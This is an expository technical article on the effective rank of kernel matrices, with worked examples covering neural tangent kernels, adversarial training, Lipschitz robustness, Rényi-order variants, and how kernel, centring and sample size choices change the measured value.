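# Effective rank of a kernel matrix as a measure of dataset complexity, and what it says about the capacity robust classifiers need

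## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The effective rank of a kernel matrix measures how evenly a set of data points spreads over independent directions, under a chosen measure of similarity between the points. It lies between 1 and the number of points, and machine-learning researchers have treated it as a rough gauge of a dataset's complexity. Separate research studies robust classifiers, which are models whose answers stay the same when their inputs are changed slightly to cause errors. Theory and experiment both suggest that such models must be larger than ordinary ones, often much larger. Can we use a dataset's effective rank to tell how large a model must be to classify that dataset robustly?

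The question comes from a remark Loo, Hasani and colleagues made in 2022 in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They tracked the effective rank of kernels taken from image classifiers during training and observed that it "could be interpreted as the complexity of the dataset under the kernel". They also noted that earlier work had shown robust classifiers need more model capacity, but said the precise relationship between the two notions of complexity was unclear. They offered no theorem or experiment on that relationship.

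The two papers they cited for the claim about capacity concern different things. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, count a model's parameters. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, count training examples, and their main result holds for models of any size. So part of the difficulty is that the question uses "capacity" for more than one requirement.

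Later work has not settled the question. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated this interpretation but also suggested that a large effective rank may only mean that the features in the kernel matter more equally. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived a condition under which small changes to the inputs raise a measure closely related to effective rank, but they did not connect this to model size.

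### Kernels and eigenvalues

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. Applying it to every pair among N data points fills an N by N table, the kernel matrix. The simplest kernel is the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add. Take three points in the plane, A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). Their kernel matrix is

| | A | B | C |
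|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2, 1 and 0. Each one measures how far the data spread from the origin along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Here the main direction runs through B. The three points reach 0.8, 1 and 0.6 along it, and the squares of these distances add up to 2. Along the perpendicular direction the squares add up to 1. The last eigenvalue is 0 because the points lie in a plane and have no third direction to spread along.

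Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all three gives the eigenvalue shares, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which is about 1.89. It is slightly below 2 because one direction carries more of the spread than the other. Three identical points would have an effective rank of exactly 1.

The words "under the kernel" in Loo and colleagues' remark matter because effective rank depends on the kernel as well as the points. Squaring every inner product gives another valid kernel, and the matrix it produces for the same three points has eigenvalues of about 1.73, 1 and 0.27 and an effective rank of about 2.45. The new kernel compares the points through products of their coordinates, and that larger space has room for a third direction.

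### The neural tangent kernel

Loo and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a kernel derived from a neural network, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The parameter gradient for an input lists how quickly the network's output for that input changes as each parameter changes. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their parameter gradients.

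For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a = 2 and b = 1, and outputs a·(x + b) when x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. When x + b is positive, the output's sensitivity to a is x + b, and its sensitivity to b is a. The gradient is therefore (2, 2) at x = 1 and (4, 2) at x = 3, and the NTK of the two inputs is 2·4 + 2·2 = 12. This value predicts how training on one input changes the output at the other. Moving the parameters by 0.01 times the gradient at x = 1 raises the output at x = 3 by about 0.01 × 12 = 0.12.

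The same step also changes a and b, which changes the kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change vanishes as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, so the NTK stays fixed throughout training. They also showed that, for squared-error training in that limit, the network learns fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In a finite network the kernel does change during training, and researchers call the kernel at a given moment the empirical NTK. Its effective rank depends on the network and its training history as well as on the data.

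Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) give some reason to look for robustness in these eigenvalues. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, they split the NTK's predictions into one feature per eigenvector and tested how well each feature classified images under attack. The robust features mostly corresponded to the largest eigenvalues. This finding concerns which directions are robust, whereas effective rank is a count of directions.

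### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the model classifies correctly. Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the model's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 1,000 pixels, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" when the total is positive. If an image scores 5, an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.01, too little for anyone to see, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, to −5, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

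Real networks fail in the same way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 99.2% accuracy. A one-step attack, which moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the error, cut this to 6.4%. (The shifts allowed there were large, up to 0.3 on the same brightness scale.)

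Adversarial training is the usual defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on each training input, and the outer problem finds the parameters that minimise the average of these losses. With shifts of up to 0.01 per pixel, a linear classifier's worst-case score is its ordinary score minus 0.01 times the sum of its absolute weights. The cat classifier's score drops from 5 to −5. A second classifier scores only 3 on the same image, but its absolute weights sum to 100, so its score drops only to 2. Adversarial training therefore favours the second classifier, although ordinary training favours the first.

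For deep networks, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on an attack that searches for a bad perturbation and may miss the worst one. Adversarial training therefore comes with no guarantee, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, has the same weakness. It is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attack used, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

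### Smoothness as a guarantee

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. A function with constant 2 can change by at most 0.2 when its input moves by 0.1. If a classifier's score must fall by some margin before its answer changes, then no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by the score's Lipschitz constant can change the answer.

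For the cat classifier, the constant under Euclidean distance is √1,000, or about 31.6, so the safe radius is 5/31.6, or about 0.16. The attack above was about 0.32 long, twice the safe radius. When a classifier scores each class separately, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Brau and colleagues give the safe radius in this case as the margin divided by the product of √2 and the constant. A margin of 1.4 and a constant of 2 give a radius of about 0.5.

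A small Lipschitz constant is not very informative unless the margin is also known. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier's scores can be rescaled without changing its answers. Multiplying the cat classifier's scores by ten makes both its margin and its Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves the safe radius unchanged. The constant becomes informative once something fixes the scale, such as a requirement that the function match labels of −1 and +1.

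### Capacity, and three things a dataset may demand

Capacity here means the number of adjustable parameters, p. For example, a fully connected network with 784 inputs (the pixels of an MNIST image), 100 hidden units and 10 output scores has 785 × 100 + 101 × 10 = 79,510 parameters, counting one bias for each hidden and output unit. With 200 hidden units it has 159,010.

Network size seems to matter for robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training of the same networks had worked. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and between one and two billion parameters, which achieved higher guaranteed accuracy than earlier networks of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But "robust classification is harder"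 can mean three things, and one may be true of a dataset when the others are not.

Robustness may require more examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one cloud per class. They set the overlap so that a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. To withstand a fixed shift in every coordinate, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, so a hundredfold increase in dimension requires about ten times the data. A bigger model does not help, and once there is enough data, a linear classifier with one weight per dimension succeeds.

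A robust classifier may need more parameters for the same number of examples. According to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, fitting noisy labels on n examples in d dimensions takes about n parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

A dataset may limit how smooth a fitted function can be, however many parameters the function has. If two training inputs lie 0.1 apart and have the labels −1 and +1, any function that matches both labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/0.1 = 20.

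Practitioners already plan for data and parameters separately. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses 238 training runs to derive formulas that predict robustness, with model size and dataset size as separate inputs.

A smooth fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly answers it. Suppose a function has an average squared training error of 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an attacker may move each input by 0.1. The paper's inequality caps the training error under attack at (√0.01 + 1 × 0.1)² = 0.04. But if the labels contain unpredictable noise with variance 0.25, no function can have an expected squared error below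 0.25 on new data, even without an attack. The function's training error under attack is this low partly because the function has memorised noise in the training labels.

### What a comparison requires

The kernel matrix of the three points A, B and C does not depend on their labels, so with the inner-product kernel its effective rank is 1.89 however they are labelled. If all three are labelled +1, a constant function fits them with one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of 0. If B's label is changed to −1, any fit needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.2, because A and B are only 0.63 apart. With a fixed kernel, effective rank alone therefore cannot determine how smooth a fit can be or how many parameters it takes. It might still track the capacity a robust classifier needs across realistic datasets, or be one part of a formula that also includes the number of examples and the label noise.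 The case is less clear for the empirical NTK of a trained network, because it is computed from parameters that the labels have influenced.

To find out whether the effective rank of a kernel matrix indicates how much capacity a robust classifier needs, we have to compute the effective rank correctly from the eigenvalues, using a kernel and a data sample for which the result is meaningful. We also have to estimate the required capacity without using the effective rank. We can then compare the two, by theorem where one exists and otherwise by worked example and experiment.

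## Computing effective rank from the eigenvalues

Effective rank comes from signal processing. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, which for a kernel matrix is the number of eigenvalues above zero. Rank counts a direction with a millionth of the spread exactly like a direction with half of it, and it can only jump from one whole number to another. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version that varies smoothly, so that an algorithm could lower it by small adjustments. For a kernel matrix their procedure is:

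1. Compute the N eigenvalues.
2. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get the shares p_i. (The sum should equal the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is a useful check.)
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i, with natural logarithms and with 0 log 0 counted as 0.
4. Take exp(H).

Suppose ten data points form four groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 identical points, and the kernel is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The nonzero eigenvalues are then the group sizes, as Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*. (The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, is the effective rank of a kernel matrix with ones on its diagonal.) Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum, 10, gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, followed by six zeros. The four nonzero shares contribute 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230 to the entropy, which is therefore 1.280. The effective rank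 is exp(1.280), or about 3.60. It is a little below 4 because the four groups are unequal in size.

Any base works for the logarithm, provided that step 4 raises the same base to the power H. It is easy to mix bases by mistake. For example, the entropy of these shares is 1.846 in base 2, and exp(1.846) gives an effective rank of 6.34, although four directions can have an effective rank of at most 4.

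Roy and Vetterli's own example is a 4 by 4 matrix with an adjustable correlation ρ. We can picture it as the kernel matrix of the four corners of a square, where neighbouring corners have similarity ρ and opposite corners have similarity ρ². At ρ = 0.5 it is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

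Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, so the matrix is circulant. Its eigenvalues are (1 + ρ)², 1 − ρ² twice, and (1 − ρ)². At ρ = 0.5 these are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The shares are 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625, and the effective rank is about 3.08, although the rank is 4. At ρ = 0.9 the effective rank falls to 1.49, but the rank stays at 4 until ρ = 1, where all four corners become identical and the rank drops to 1.

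A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors often produce a few tiny ones, which a program has to set to zero before taking logarithms. Tiny positive errors are harder to notice, and they matter because the entropy is sensitive to large numbers of small shares. Ten thousand spurious shares of 10⁻⁷ each, about the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic, add 0.016 to the entropy and so raise the effective rank by 1.6%. The algorithm in *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) discards shares of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, so it would keep all of these.

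### The smallest and largest possible values

For any kernel matrix that isn't all zeros,

1 ≤ effective rank ≤ rank ≤ N.

The lower bound holds because every share p lies between 0 and 1, so no term −p log p is negative. The entropy is therefore at least 0, and its exponential is at least 1. Equality holds only when every term is 0, which requires one share to be 1 and the others to be 0. With the inner-product kernel, this means that all the points lie on a single line through the origin, though they need not be identical.

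For the upper bound, let r be the rank, so that r of the shares are above zero. The proof uses the fact that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the nonzero shares gives

H − log r = Σ p_i log(1/(r p_i)) ≤ Σ p_i (1/(r p_i) − 1) = Σ (1/r − p_i) = 1 − 1 = 0.

So H is at most log r, and the effective rank is at most r. Equality requires r p_i = 1 for every nonzero share, so the nonzero eigenvalues must all be equal.

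An N by N matrix has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, which gives the last inequality. The effective rank equals N only when all N eigenvalues are equal. The kernel matrix then has the same number along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so every pair of different points has zero similarity.

The choice of kernel can limit the effective rank to much less than N. With the inner-product kernel, the rank cannot exceed the number of input coordinates, so the effective rank of MNIST images is at most 784, even when the sample contains all 60,000 training images.

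### Scaling, rotating and adding

Multiplying the kernel matrix by a positive constant doesn't change each eigenvalue's share of the total, so the effective rank stays the same. Roy and Vetterli also proved that multiplying a matrix by a unitary matrix doesn't change its effective rank. With the inner-product kernel, rotating all the data points together preserves every inner product, so the kernel matrix stays exactly the same. Reordering the points rearranges the matrix's rows and columns but keeps its eigenvalues.

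Rescaling only some of the points can change the effective rank. The kernel matrix for the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so its effective rank is 2. If we move the first point to (3, 0), the eigenvalues become 9 and 1, their shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank falls to about 1.38. The points are still perpendicular, but most of the spread now lies along one direction.

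Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank is also subadditive, meaning that if A and B are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, the effective rank of A + B is at most the effective rank of A plus that of B.

Put the eigenvalues of both matrices into one list and divide everything by their combined sum. Let t be the fraction of that sum that comes from A. The entropy of the combined list is then a weighted average of two quantities, log(erank(A)/t) with weight t and log(erank(B)/(1 − t)) with weight 1 − t, where erank stands for effective rank. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. That average is

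t · erank(A)/t + (1 − t) · erank(B)/(1 − t) = erank(A) + erank(B).

The last step is to compare the combined list with the eigenvalues of A + B. When we add the matrices, directions from A and B can overlap and reinforce each other. By a standard theorem, the eigenvalues of A + B, padded with zeros to the same length, are at least as unequal as the combined list. More unequal shares have lower entropy, so the result follows. Roy and Vetterli could not extend the argument to arbitrary matrices, but kernel matrices always meet the argument's condition.

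The result applies to the neural tangent kernel. An inner product of parameter gradients is a sum over parameters, so we can split it into one sum per layer, and the network's kernel matrix is the sum of its layers' matrices. Its effective rank is therefore at most the sum of the layers' effective ranks, but it can be lower than that of a single layer. In the example with eigenvalues 9 and 1, adding a matrix with eigenvalues 8 and 0 to one with eigenvalues 1 and 1 lowered the effective rank from 2 to 1.38. Ordinary rank never falls when we add kernel matrices.

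### What the number counts

Roy and Vetterli gave a concrete meaning to a fractional effective rank such as 3.60, which can't be a literal count of directions in the data. They adapted a result on describing random signals that L. L. Campbell published in 1960.

Suppose random vectors vary along four independent directions, which account for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the total variance. Describing one vector takes four coefficients, one per direction. Multiplying the expansions of ten such vectors together describes them jointly. Each term in the product combines one direction from each vector, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 terms, and a term's share of the total variance is the product of the shares of its ten directions.

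In a typical term, each direction appears in proportion to its share, so the first appears four times, the second three times, the third twice and the fourth once. Such a term accounts for 0.4⁴ × 0.3³ × 0.2² × 0.1, or about 2.76 millionths, of the variance. About 362,000 terms of that size would make up the whole variance, and the tenth root of 362,000 is 3.60.

With only ten vectors this count is rough, because many terms depart from the typical proportions. As the number of vectors R grows, nearly all the variance is in terms close to those proportions. Campbell showed that the error from keeping only K terms can vanish in the limit, with K^(1/R) approaching exp(H). The effective rank is thus the average number of significant coefficients per vector when many vectors are coded together. Yang, Gibson and He (2005), in *Coefficient rate and lossy source coding*, supported Campbell's interpretation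 with two new derivations, one of which connects it more closely to a signal's bandwidth.

Campbell's coefficient rate applies to an infinitely long random signal whose statistics do not change over time. Roy and Vetterli showed that as we take longer stretches of such a signal, the ratio of the covariance matrix's effective rank to the stretch's length approaches this rate. The effective rank therefore grows in proportion to the number of samples.

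When the matrix is a kernel matrix, each random vector has one entry per data point, and the kernel determines how the entries vary together. We can think of the entries as the values of a random function on the dataset. The effective rank measures how many coefficients per function are needed to describe many of these functions together. This partly explains what "complexity of the dataset under the kernel" means, but it applies to functions typical of the kernel. The dataset's actual labels may follow a much simpler or much more irregular function.

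Effective rank is also not the number of directions to keep when compressing a single dataset. In the example, keeping the three largest directions discards 10% of the variance, and whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose.

### The Rényi family

Other formulas also turn eigenvalue shares into an effective number of directions. The best known belong to a single family, which takes its name from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The member of order α is

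R_α = (Σ p_i^α)^(1/(1 − α)),

where the sum runs over the nonzero shares. At α = 0 every nonzero share contributes 1, so R_0 is the rank. The formula breaks down at α = 1, but as α approaches 1 its value approaches exp(H), the effective rank. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. As α grows without limit, the largest share dominates and the value approaches 1 divided by that share, which is the largest-eigenvalue effective rank.

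| Order | Name | Formula | Shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Circulant matrix, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rank | number of nonzero p_i | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Effective rank | exp(−Σ p_i log p_i) | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 1/Σ p_i² | 3.33 | 2.56 |
| ∞ | Largest-eigenvalue effective rank | 1/max p_i | 2.50 | 1.78 |

R_α never increases as the order α increases. Each R_α is 1 divided by an average of the shares, with each share weighted by its own size. Order 0 uses the harmonic mean, order 1 the geometric mean, order 2 the ordinary mean and order infinity the maximum. In the first example these are 0.25, 0.278, 0.30 and 0.40. Across all orders, including those in between, the average never decreases as the order increases, so its reciprocal never increases. The averages are all equal only when the nonzero shares are equal.

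The effective rank of order infinity, which uses only the largest eigenvalue, is at most the participation ratio (order 2) and at least the square root of the participation ratio. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proves this in two lines. The sum of the squared shares is at most the largest share, because each squared share is at most the largest share times the share itself, and the shares sum to 1. The sum is also at least the square of the largest share, which is one of its terms. Taking reciprocals gives both bounds.

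The effective rank is not tied to either of them in this way. Suppose one direction has half of the total and 10,000 others split the rest equally. The largest-eigenvalue version is 2 and the participation ratio is just under 4, but the effective rank is 200. This shape is plausible. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the diversity of text written by language models, warns that the effective rank and the participation ratio can disagree when the shares have a heavy tail. It also notes that the mean direction dominates the eigenvalues unless one first subtracts the mean from the data.

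The choice of order can change which of two datasets counts as more complex. A second dataset with 20 equal directions scores 20 on every version. The dataset with the long tail is ten times as complex as this one by effective rank, but about a fifth as complex by participation ratio.

The measures also differ widely on real data. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, analysed 30 personality scores from 617,180 people in the United States. The effective rank of the scores' correlation matrix was 17.47, the participation ratio 10.78 and the largest-eigenvalue version 4.44. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, found that the order also affects how the measure changes with network width. They trained small language models with feed-forward layers of different widths and computed the effective rank and participation ratio from the covariance of the layers'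 activations. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, most of the added width went into directions with little variance. The fitted trends imply that doubling the width multiplies the effective rank by about 1.6 but the participation ratio by only about 1.2.

Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use because it weights each eigenvalue in proportion to its size, and considers order infinity too insensitive for most practical work. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent abilities a set of benchmarks measures, prefers order 2 because overstating that number would give false confidence in the benchmarks. Whether overestimating or underestimating is worse depends on the application. A comparison between datasets should use the same order throughout, chosen beforehand.

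The higher orders are also easier to compute. The squares of a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its squared entries, so the participation ratio can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, as the square of the diagonal sum divided by the sum of all squared entries. For the three points A, B and C of the earlier example, the diagonal sum is 3 and the squared entries add up to 5, which gives 9/5 = 1.8. The effective rank must lie between the participation ratio and the rank, and here 1.89 lies between 1.8 and 2. The same check can test any program that computes effective rank. The largest-eigenvalue version requires only the diagonal sum and one eigenvalue, so it is convenient in proofs, including one of a robustness bound.

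Authors use the name "effective rank" for several members of the family. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* it means the largest-eigenvalue version, and in *Differential Functionalism* (2026) it means the participation ratio. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) reports both the largest-eigenvalue and Shannon versions for its kernel matrices and gives them separate symbols. Readers comparing published figures have to look up the formula behind each one.

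### Singular values and eigenvalues

A more common error is to apply the right formula to the wrong matrix. Suppose each data point has a list of features, and the kernel of two points is the inner product of their lists. If these lists are the rows of a feature matrix Φ, then the kernel matrix is K = ΦΦᵀ.

The singular values of Φ measure how strongly it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues of K are the squares of these singular values. Squaring makes unequal numbers more unequal, so the eigenvalues' shares of their total differ from the singular values' shares of theirs, and the two entropies differ too.

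The points (3, 0) and (0, 1) show the difference. Their feature matrix has singular values 3 and 1, whose shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, and the exponential of the entropy of these shares is about 1.75. Their kernel matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 1, whose shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is about 1.38.

Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any matrix, using its singular values. K is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values are its eigenvalues. The effective rank is therefore 1.75 for Φ and 1.38 for K. People probably confuse the two numbers because both come from this definition, but it is a mistake to report 1.75 as the effective rank of K.

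*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed a well-known score of the first kind for judging, without labels, how useful the features of a self-supervised image network are. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the feature matrix's normalised singular values, with a small constant added to each normalised value for numerical stability. Ignoring that constant, the score is never lower than the effective rank of the corresponding kernel matrix, and the two are equal only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

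The gap can be large when the singular values decay slowly. If 1,000 singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, the exponential of the entropy is about 180 when computed from the singular values and about 5.1 when computed from their squares. A table that compared a RankMe score for one dataset with a kernel-matrix effective rank for another would mostly show the difference in method.

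Some recent work uses both singular values and their squares. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports RankMe and a "covariance effective rank" as separate measures of the same video representations. The second measure uses squared singular values, but it also centres and standardises the features first, so the two measures differ in more than the squaring. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies Roy and Vetterli's formula to a network's weight matrices, using shares of the unsquared singular values, and to the covariance of its features, using shares of the squared ones. The two resulting "effective ranks" are on different scales.

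The opposite mistake is to square twice. Many routines, including the one in *Toward Better Geometric Representations*, take a feature matrix and square its singular values internally. If we give such a routine the kernel matrix of the two points, it squares the eigenvalues 9 and 1 to get 81 and 1. This gives an effective rank of about 1.07, compared with 1.38 from the eigenvalues themselves and 1.75 from their square roots. The published routine also subtracts the column means first, which changes the result again.

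There are two safe ways to get the kernel-matrix value. One is to build K and use its eigenvalues as they are. The other is to compute the singular values of Φ and square them once, which takes less computation when there are far fewer features than data points. For the neural tangent kernel, the features of an input are its parameter gradients, which usually far outnumber the data points. With the small MNIST network of 100 hidden units, the feature matrix of 1,000 images has 79,510 columns for each output score, while the kernel matrix is 1,000 by 1,000.

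## Choosing the kernel and the sample

A dataset has no effective rank of its own. Somebody has to choose a kernel, decide whether to centre the kernel matrix and settle how many data points to include, and each choice can change the result severalfold. Even the three points A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1) can score almost anything between 1 and 3:

| Kernel | A and B | B and C | A and C | Effective rank |
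|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.93 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 10 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 1.02 |
| Infinite-width NTK, one hidden layer | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 2.19 |

### The kernel

The linear kernel is the plain inner product, which has no settings and measures how the raw coordinates spread. Long vectors have large inner products, so bright images count for more than dark ones. Dividing each inner product by the lengths of both vectors prevents this and leaves the cosine of the angle between them. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) notes that the same step works for any kernel with positive values on its diagonal. The normalised kernel is k(x, x′)/√(k(x, x)·k(x′, x′)). For the points (3, 0) and (0, 1), normalising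 the linear kernel raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 2.

The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. If σ is much smaller than the distances between the points, every similarity between different points is close to 0, the eigenvalues are nearly equal and the effective rank approaches N. If σ is much larger than those distances, every similarity is close to 1, one eigenvalue makes up almost all of the eigenvalues' sum and the effective rank approaches 1. We can therefore get any value between 1 and N for any set of distinct points by adjusting σ. The units of the data also matter, because dividing all pixel values by 255 while keeping σ fixed has the same effect as multiplying σ by 255.

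*Block Basis Factorization for Scalable Kernel Evaluation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2015) counts how many eigenvalues of the kernel matrix exceed a set fraction of the largest one at different bandwidths. On Abalone, a dataset of 4,177 shellfish, all 4,177 eigenvalues did at the narrowest bandwidth. At a bandwidth 64 times wider, only 66 exceeded a ten-thousandth of the largest, and 11 exceeded a hundredth.

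People often choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, keeping the value that best predicts held-out labels. Wang and colleagues found in synthetic data that the best bandwidth depends strongly on how sharply the boundary between classes curves. In four real datasets, the smallest class did best at a narrower bandwidth than the one cross-validation chose for the whole dataset. Using the overall bandwidth instead lowered that class's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, by 5% to 100%. A cross-validated bandwidth depends on the labels, and so does any effective rank computed with it. Describing the inputs alone requires a rule that ignores the labels, such as setting σ to the median distance between points.

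The infinite-width NTK depends on the network's architecture but not on its training or random starting weights. The table uses the NTK of a network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise), no biases, and starting weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, this NTK is proportional to 2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ, which is scaled here so that each point has similarity 1 to itself. A deeper network or a different activation function would give a different kernel and a different effective rank.

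The empirical NTK also depends on the starting weights and the stage of training. If a classifier has ten output scores, each image has ten parameter gradients. We can use the gradient of one score or join all ten into one long list, which adds the ten kernels together. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) uses the joined list. When the empirical NTKs of two datasets differ in effective rank, the cause could be the inputs, the labels or the training. A fixed kernel depends on neither the labels nor the training, so it is better for comparing datasets. The empirical NTK is more useful for studying how training changes a particular network.

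### Centring

Centring subtracts the average feature vector from each point's feature vector. We can do this without knowing the features. We take each entry of the kernel matrix, subtract the means of its row and column, then add back the mean of the whole matrix.

Suppose 500 points each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.5 to every other point. The vector of all ones is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5. Any vector whose entries sum to 0 is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and there are 499 independent vectors of this kind. The eigenvalues add up to 500, so the shares are 0.501 once and 0.001 for each of the other 499. The entropy is

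0.501 × log(1/0.501) + 499 × 0.001 × log(1,000) = 0.346 + 3.447 = 3.793,

and the effective rank is exp(3.793), or about 44.

Centring reduces the eigenvalue of the all-ones vector to 0 and leaves the other 499 at 0.5. The nonzero shares are now equal, so the effective rank is exactly 499. The points share one large component and are otherwise as different from one another as they can be. Image data tend to have such a component because pixel values, and therefore the inner products between images, are never negative.

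Centring can also lower the effective rank. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an effective rank of 2 before centring and 1 afterwards, because the centred vectors lie on a single line.

*Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (Bach, 2022) and *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) study uncentred entropies. *Noisy Quantum Kernel Machines* (Heyraud, Li and colleagues, 2022) centres the kernel, which amounts to considering only functions whose average output is zero, and shows that this loses no generality for squared-error training on balanced classes. Centring makes sense if the classifier has a separate bias term that can fit the average label, since the shared component then adds little. Values being compared should all follow the same convention.

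### The number of data points

Loo and colleagues measured their networks on 500 points, so none of their values could exceed 500, however varied the full dataset was.

An effective rank well below N can still depend on N. If every pair of points has similarity 0.5, the uncentred effective rank is roughly 2√N, so it rises from 44 at 500 points to 89 at 2,000 and keeps growing as more points are added.

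Some growth with N is unavoidable. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves that for independent draws and a kernel with ones on its diagonal, the expected entropy never falls as the sample grows. This is because a sample's covariance matrix is the average of the covariance matrices of its smaller subsamples, and the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies.

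The shortfall can be large. Suppose there are 16,384 equally common categories, and the kernel is 1 within a category and 0 between categories. With unlimited data, the effective rank would be 16,384. With a sample of 20,000 points, the expected entropy corresponds to an effective rank of only about 10,200, because some categories don't appear in the sample and others appear several times.

The number of samples needed for the effective rank to settle depends on the kernel. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) represented each ImageNet photograph by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a pretrained network computes from the image. With the cosine kernel, the effective rank had almost settled by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel on the same embeddings, it was still rising markedly at 20,000. They found the same contrast for photographs of faces,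 video clips and synthetic text. In the 2026 study, Farnia and colleagues also found the effective rank still rising at 20,000 images on three image collections.

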